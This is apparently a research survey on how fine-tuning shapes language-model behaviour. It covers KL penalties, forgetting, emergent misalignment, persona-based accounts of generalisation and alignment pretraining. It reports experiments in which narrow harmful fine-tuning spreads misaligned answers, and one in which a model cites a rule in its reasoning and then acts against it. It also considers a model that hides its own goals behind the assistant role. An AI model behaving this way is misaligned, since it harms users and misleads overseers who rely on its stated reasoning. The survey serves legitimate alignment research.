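If the network can represent every distribution, the first round produces the starting policy conditioned on success, and later rounds don't change it. With more limited networks, the procedure still converges to the nearest successful policy if the representable policies form an exponential family and the fitting errors have a finite sum. Neural network policies generally don't form an exponential family, and a real update takes only a small step toward the fit. The proof makes a tendency toward the nearest successful policy plausible but does not establish how strong it is in practice.

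Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about on-policy samples by removing other parts of reinforcement learning. Training with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and without one gave similar results, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports little harm from removing the penalty. Full reinforcement learning may not be necessary either. When Chen and colleagues had a model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones caused little or no forgetting.

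*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model that mixes an old and a new component. It proves that the best policy under an objective like reinforcement learning's keeps the right share of probability on the old component. But the target distribution in this model includes the old behavior, whereas a reward for solving puzzles contains no information about how to hold a conversation.

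### A KL penalty against unwanted generalization

Besides forgetting, fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow harmful behavior spreads to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several safeguards, including inoculation prompting, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two of the safeguards use the measures discussed here.

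The first is a KL penalty relative to the original model, computed on the training data. The second adds a few ordinary examples to the training data and chooses them by likelihood. To find these examples, the researchers compared the average negative log-likelihood per token of each answer under the aligned model, L_a, with its average under several deliberately misaligned ones, L_m:

score = (L_m − L_a) / (L_a + ε),

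where ε is a small constant that keeps answers with a very low L_a from dominating. An answer with 0.5 nats per token under the aligned model and 0.8 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.6. High-scoring answers are those that misalignment makes less natural, so training on them should resist it. The researchers excluded refusals, which otherwise ranked near the top and made the model less coherent.

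The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on bad legal or medical advice. "Elsewhere" refers to unrelated questions, and "in domain" to new questions on the trained subject. The additional examples made up 5% of the data.

| Safeguard | Legal, elsewhere | Legal, in domain | Medical, elsewhere | Medical, in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
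| KL penalty | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.3 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 52.0 |
| Examples chosen by likelihood | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

Both methods reduced the spread by more than 90% on these two subjects, but the KL penalty also held back the behavior that the data was meant to teach, while choosing examples by likelihood did not. However, training on examples chosen by likelihood made between 10% and 15% of answers elsewhere incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the penalty. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences, such as 1.6 against 1.5, mean little.

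Harmless tasks gave conflicting evidence on whether a KL penalty blocks unnatural targets. Kaczér and colleagues created algebra problems in which the arithmetic signs swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached only 0% or 1%. The penalty did not lower accuracy when the signs kept their usual meanings. But on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty.

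The researchers had expected both tasks to be improbable under the original model but did not report its likelihoods. The Faroese answers are passages from a text in the prompt, so the model may have assigned them fairly high probability once the form of the answer was established. The altered signs contradict something the model predicts with high confidence. Even so, low likelihood does not fully explain the failure. The penalty's coefficient was 0.1, and if the loss and the penalty have the same scale, the best policy would raise a token's probability from one in a million to nearly 70%. Answers with several such tokens would be right less often, but some should still be right. Slow optimization or the way the code scaled the penalty may have contributed.

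The penalty also did not reliably prevent forgetting. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented news, its mathematics score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without a penalty and only to 36.2% with one. The seven-billion-parameter version fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it. A penalty applied to news articles may do little to preserve mathematical ability because the two kinds of text differ so much. In the misalignment experiments, the training data and the test both consisted of questions to an assistant, so a penalty applied to the training data would be more likely to carry over to the test.

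### Forecasts that remain untested

Most of the evidence on KL uses the value a run has already reached, which a developer cannot measure beforehand. Shenfeld and colleagues used this value, as did those who tried to replicate their result. A developer can calculate the minimum KL in advance from the prior likelihoods, but nobody has tested whether it predicts forgetting. It could not have explained the differences between methods in the parity experiment, because every method had the same target, but it might explain differences between targets when the method stays the same. The closest thing to such a test is a simulation by Chen and colleagues with one-dimensional distributions, in which reinforcement learning began to forget once the new target was far enough from the starting policy.

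Prior likelihood has a somewhat better record of predicting side effects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues found a threshold in a keyword's probability before training that predicts whether learning a new fact will affect unrelated answers. This threshold has not been tested on behaviors such as refusal or sycophancy.

Researchers have only partly tested whether the measures predict how much training a target needs. Slocum and colleagues showed that egregious falsehoods need more documents than plausible ones, but did not relate the number of documents to log-probability. Doing so would show whether each additional nat adds a fixed number of documents or multiplies the number required. Their r² of 0.6 concerns whether training reaches the target, and only for one method using 40,000 documents.

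No study has tested whether either measure predicts when a prompt would do as well as training. Slocum and colleagues implanted the same 24 statements by prompting and by fine-tuning, so a first test could use their data to check whether a statement's prior log-probability predicts how far the prompted model falls short of the fine-tuned one. The result would probably depend on what the models were asked, since the prompted model did well in ordinary tasks but gave way when challenged.

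## From likely behavior to natural goals

Developers often train a behavior to instill something broader. They may reward honest answers on a few thousand prompts and hope that the model will be honest on all others. The target is then a goal, meaning something that a model's choices consistently promote, including in situations that training never covered. Prior likelihood and KL divergence compare probabilities of responses, so it is unclear whether they can measure how natural a goal is.

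### Different goals behind the same answers

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a simple case in which two goals lead to the same behavior. A model acts as a dispatcher and chooses one of five ships for a trade route. It could aim for the highest profit or follow a fictional charter of seven rules. In each of 8,192 fine-tuning examples, the most profitable ship is also the one the charter requires.

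The argument that the two measures cannot tell such goals apart has two premises:

1. Different goals can call for the same responses on all the training prompts.
2. Prior likelihood and KL divergence, measured on those prompts, depend only on the probabilities of responses to them.

So each measure has the same value for both goals. If the untrained model picks the right ship one time in five, training it to always pick that ship requires a KL divergence of at least −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 nats, whether the model picks it for profit or because of the charter.

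Responses often include reasoning, and one could object to the first premise that this reasoning should differ between the goals. But stated reasons can mislead. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model that had already trained on documents about the charter. The model often cited the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

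Another option is to measure the base model on prompts where the goals conflict. Its answers there show which goal better fits its behavior before training, but not what training will do, because likelihood and KL divergence treat each prompt separately. Predicting the effect of training requires a theory of how training on some prompts changes the answers to others.

In the main experiment, the documents a model was trained on before fine-tuning determined which goal it followed. Baines and colleagues first trained copies of the base model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers. One copy's documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and another's described dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same ambiguous examples. On new prompts where the goals conflicted, the first copy chose the charter's ship 90% of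 the time and the second chose the profitable one 92% of the time.

### Personas as hypotheses

Anthropic's essay on the persona selection model, from February 2026, offers a theory of this kind. It proposes that pretraining gives a language model a probability distribution over characters and that later training updates this distribution. Characters that would probably have given the training responses gain probability, and the others lose it:

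P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × the product, over examples, of P(response | prompt, persona).

The Bayesian reading of KL-regularized training applies the same rule to single responses. Here, each hypothesis is instead a persona that responds to every prompt, so evidence from one prompt changes the predictions for all the others. If two personas fit the training data equally well, the one that was more likely beforehand remains more likely. The prior over personas adds information that responses to the training prompts lack, so it supplements the argument about the dispatchers rather than refuting it.

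Much of the evidence for the persona theory comes from models generalizing in surprising ways. For example, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states. According to the theory, the bird names were evidence about when the character lived. The success of inoculation prompting also fits the theory, because writing insecure code is weak evidence of malice when the user has asked for it.

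Experiments on activations support the claim that the personas exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a few directions in the original model's activations that represent personas. Removing these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished model. Neither result shows that training weighs personas according to Bayes' rule.

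Other results fit the theory less well. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on certain human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. Perhaps a document is evidence about its author and not about the assistant, so the format of an example would matter as much as its content. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning can also erode a model's ability to tell personas apart. If so, training would damage the hypotheses as well as reweight them.

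A commenter on Anthropic's essay objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model that stayed harmless after training on such code would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author replied that the vulnerabilities in this data look deliberate, and that the theory predicts only a rise in malicious behavior from its original level. Both points are reasonable, but the theory makes firm predictions only if someone estimates the prior odds and the strength of the evidence before training.

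### A common persona and a rare one

Suppose a base model considers a careless programmer 500 times as likely as a malicious one, and each training example is 1.3 times likelier under the malicious persona. After n examples, the odds in favor of the careless programmer are

500 / 1.3ⁿ.

The odds favor the careless programmer by about 2.6 to 1 after 20 examples, but they have reversed by the 24th and are 72 to 1 in favor of malice after 40. In logarithms, the careless programmer starts 6.2 nats ahead, and each example reduces that lead by 0.26 nats.

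This would barely show on the training prompts. If the careless programmer writes insecure code half the time and the malicious one 65% of the time, forty examples raise the rate on coding prompts from 50% to about 65%, a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats. On a question to which the careless programmer gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time, the same examples raise the rate of harmful answers from 0.2% to 59%, a divergence of 2.9 nats.

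The example treats training as exact Bayesian updating, but gradient descent works differently. In a simple model where training adjusts only the log-odds of the malicious persona, the slope is

P(malicious | example) − P(malicious).

The gradient is 0.0006 at the starting odds and 0.065 at even odds, about 110 times as large, whereas Bayes' rule moves the log odds by 0.26 nats with each example. If the step size is set so that the two methods agree at even odds, gradient descent needs over 400 examples to reverse the odds instead of 24. A rare persona may therefore be harder to bring out than Bayes' rule implies, although common optimizers enlarge small updates and could offset some of the difference.

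The example also assumes that training leaves each persona's behavior unchanged. Gradient descent could instead make the careless programmer write insecure code more often, which would fit the data without making the programmer malicious. Training also differs from Bayesian updating because a second pass through the same examples moves the parameters further but gives a Bayesian no new evidence.

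### Goals outside any persona

The essay leaves open how much of a model's behavior personas explain. In its view, it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only conditions a predictive model on new evidence. In one of its tests, a user's message describes a coin flip that will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and one that it usually avoids, but the message breaks off before the result. Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with the result that leads to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The completed text was part of the user's message, so post-training had affected more than the assistant's own lines.

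They also describe how a model could pursue a goal that none of its personas has. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. Each character would behave consistently, and only the switching would serve engagement. A more extreme possibility is that the network has its own goals and only plays the assistant. At the other extreme, it would be a neutral simulator, and all goals would belong to the characters.

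*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory also does not predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning.

Heavier training could make the theory less accurate by giving a model more opportunity to learn goals from scratch. The essay reports no noticeable sign of this in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but leaves open whether it will happen. The dispatcher experiments give some reason for concern. In a Gemma model, documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

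### Changing the prior

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects what they call the alignment prior, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when it plays a given persona. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most text about AI removed. Two more had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions and act well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

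The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it dilemmas with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in 1,503 questions based on a textbook. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. All four models received the same post-training, and the post-training figures are for a prompt that asks for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

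| Pretraining data | Base, articles | Base, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Documents about aligned AIs had a large effect that survived post-training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. In terms of personas, if the model has learned a distinct misaligned persona, each post-training example might be stronger evidence against it. But when Tice and colleagues added documents about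 misaligned AIs only in the last tenth of pretraining, the post-trained model chose misaligned options on 42.3% of the article questions, more than the model trained on ordinary data. A base model's misalignment rate is therefore not enough to predict the rate after post-training.

These documents probably did not change the models' whole character. The dilemmas closely resemble the documents, even in the textbook set, and stories about virtuous AIs in other settings helped much less. General personality scores hardly changed, and the aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The results come from multiple-choice questions, small models and one training run per condition, and post-training did not include reinforcement learning. An early draft reported that further fine-tuning on harmless tasks pushed models back toward their rates before post-training, but the researchers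 dropped this claim after a test with about 100 times as much data.

A changed prior may also be easy to override. Lowering the misalignment rate from 44.7% to 9.2% multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by eight, or 2.1 nats. If the odds of the aligned persona changed by the same factor, eight examples as informative as those in the two-persona calculation would cancel the gain.

Baines and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples with ones where the goals conflicted and the answer served the goal that the documents had not promoted. The first copy's charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and the second copy's profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues conclude that goals from such documents are brittle. But the persona account predicts a reversal, because every example that could distinguish the goals favored the rival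 goal. The account has more trouble explaining why the first copy's answers in conversation still expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. If fine-tuning had selected a profit-seeking character, those answers should have changed too, unless the character conceals its motives.

### Predicting how far a persona spreads

It is possible to forecast how far a trained behavior spreads without any theory of goals. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so in others. The two rates lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which expresses a rate as a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1):

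probit(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the trained domain).

For instance, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a rate of 50% in the trained domain would correspond to 31% in the new one, and a rate of 84% would correspond to 50%.

Models mostly shared the same line for a given pair of domains. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Exceptions included unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, where the slope was 0.16 for an OLMo model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

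The method uses a behavior's rate in the trained domain after fine-tuning and requires earlier measurements of both domains in other models. It can therefore warn developers that the behavior has probably spread, but it doesn't use the base model's probabilities and cannot predict which goal training will produce.

One finding is also hard to explain with a purely Bayesian account. Updating only the last three layers, rather than only the first three, lowered the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of domains. Once models had learned the behavior well, those trained in the last layers spread it less to other domains than those trained in the first layers, even when both showed it at the same rate in the trained domain. The starting models and examples were the same, so a prior over personas and the evidence from the data cannot explain the difference by themselves. But sycophancy spread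 almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

### Goals with no matching persona

The dispatchers' charter is fictional, so a model that has trained on no documents about it has presumably never learned a character who follows it. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on examples of five of the charter's seven rules, in which the charter conflicted with profit and always took priority. The model learned those five rules fully but followed the other two only 19% of the time. When the model was first trained on documents about the whole charter, it followed those two 53% of the time. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them.

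Developers can try to add a persona that a model lacks. Tice and colleagues invented a token, added stories in which it names a virtuous being, and found that a model told to act as that being chose misaligned options less often than one acting as an AI persona learned from ordinary data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person moral reflections by a new character into about 10% of pretraining documents. Models trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models trained on them only at the end. The gap grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one trained on more data. But the benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the new character, so the assistant does not adopt a persona just because the model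 has learned it.

Without such additions, the prior probability of an unfamiliar goal may be undefined rather than low, because Bayes' rule can only reweight hypotheses already in the distribution. The base model still gives a positive probability to any list of responses that would serve the goal, but that probability comes from other personas that happen to give the same responses. If each of 1,000 choices independently has a one-in-five chance of matching the charter, the whole list has a negative log-probability of 1,609 nats. This figure measures how improbable it is that other personas would match the charter by coincidence, not the prior probability of a character who cares about it.

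The boundary is not sharp, because a model might be able to build a new goal from familiar parts. Many characters follow written rules, so a prompt containing the charter might produce a dispatcher who obeys all seven of its rules. The goal would then have some prior probability, however small, from contexts in which someone states it. A goal that nobody can describe in terms the model can interpret does not get prior probability in this way.

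Sampling cannot distinguish a very rare persona from a missing one, since neither would appear, but we should expect training to affect them differently. If the persona is rare, enough examples should bring out the rest of the character, including behavior the examples never showed. If it is missing, training has to build something new, and the base model's probabilities give little indication of how the result will behave on other prompts.
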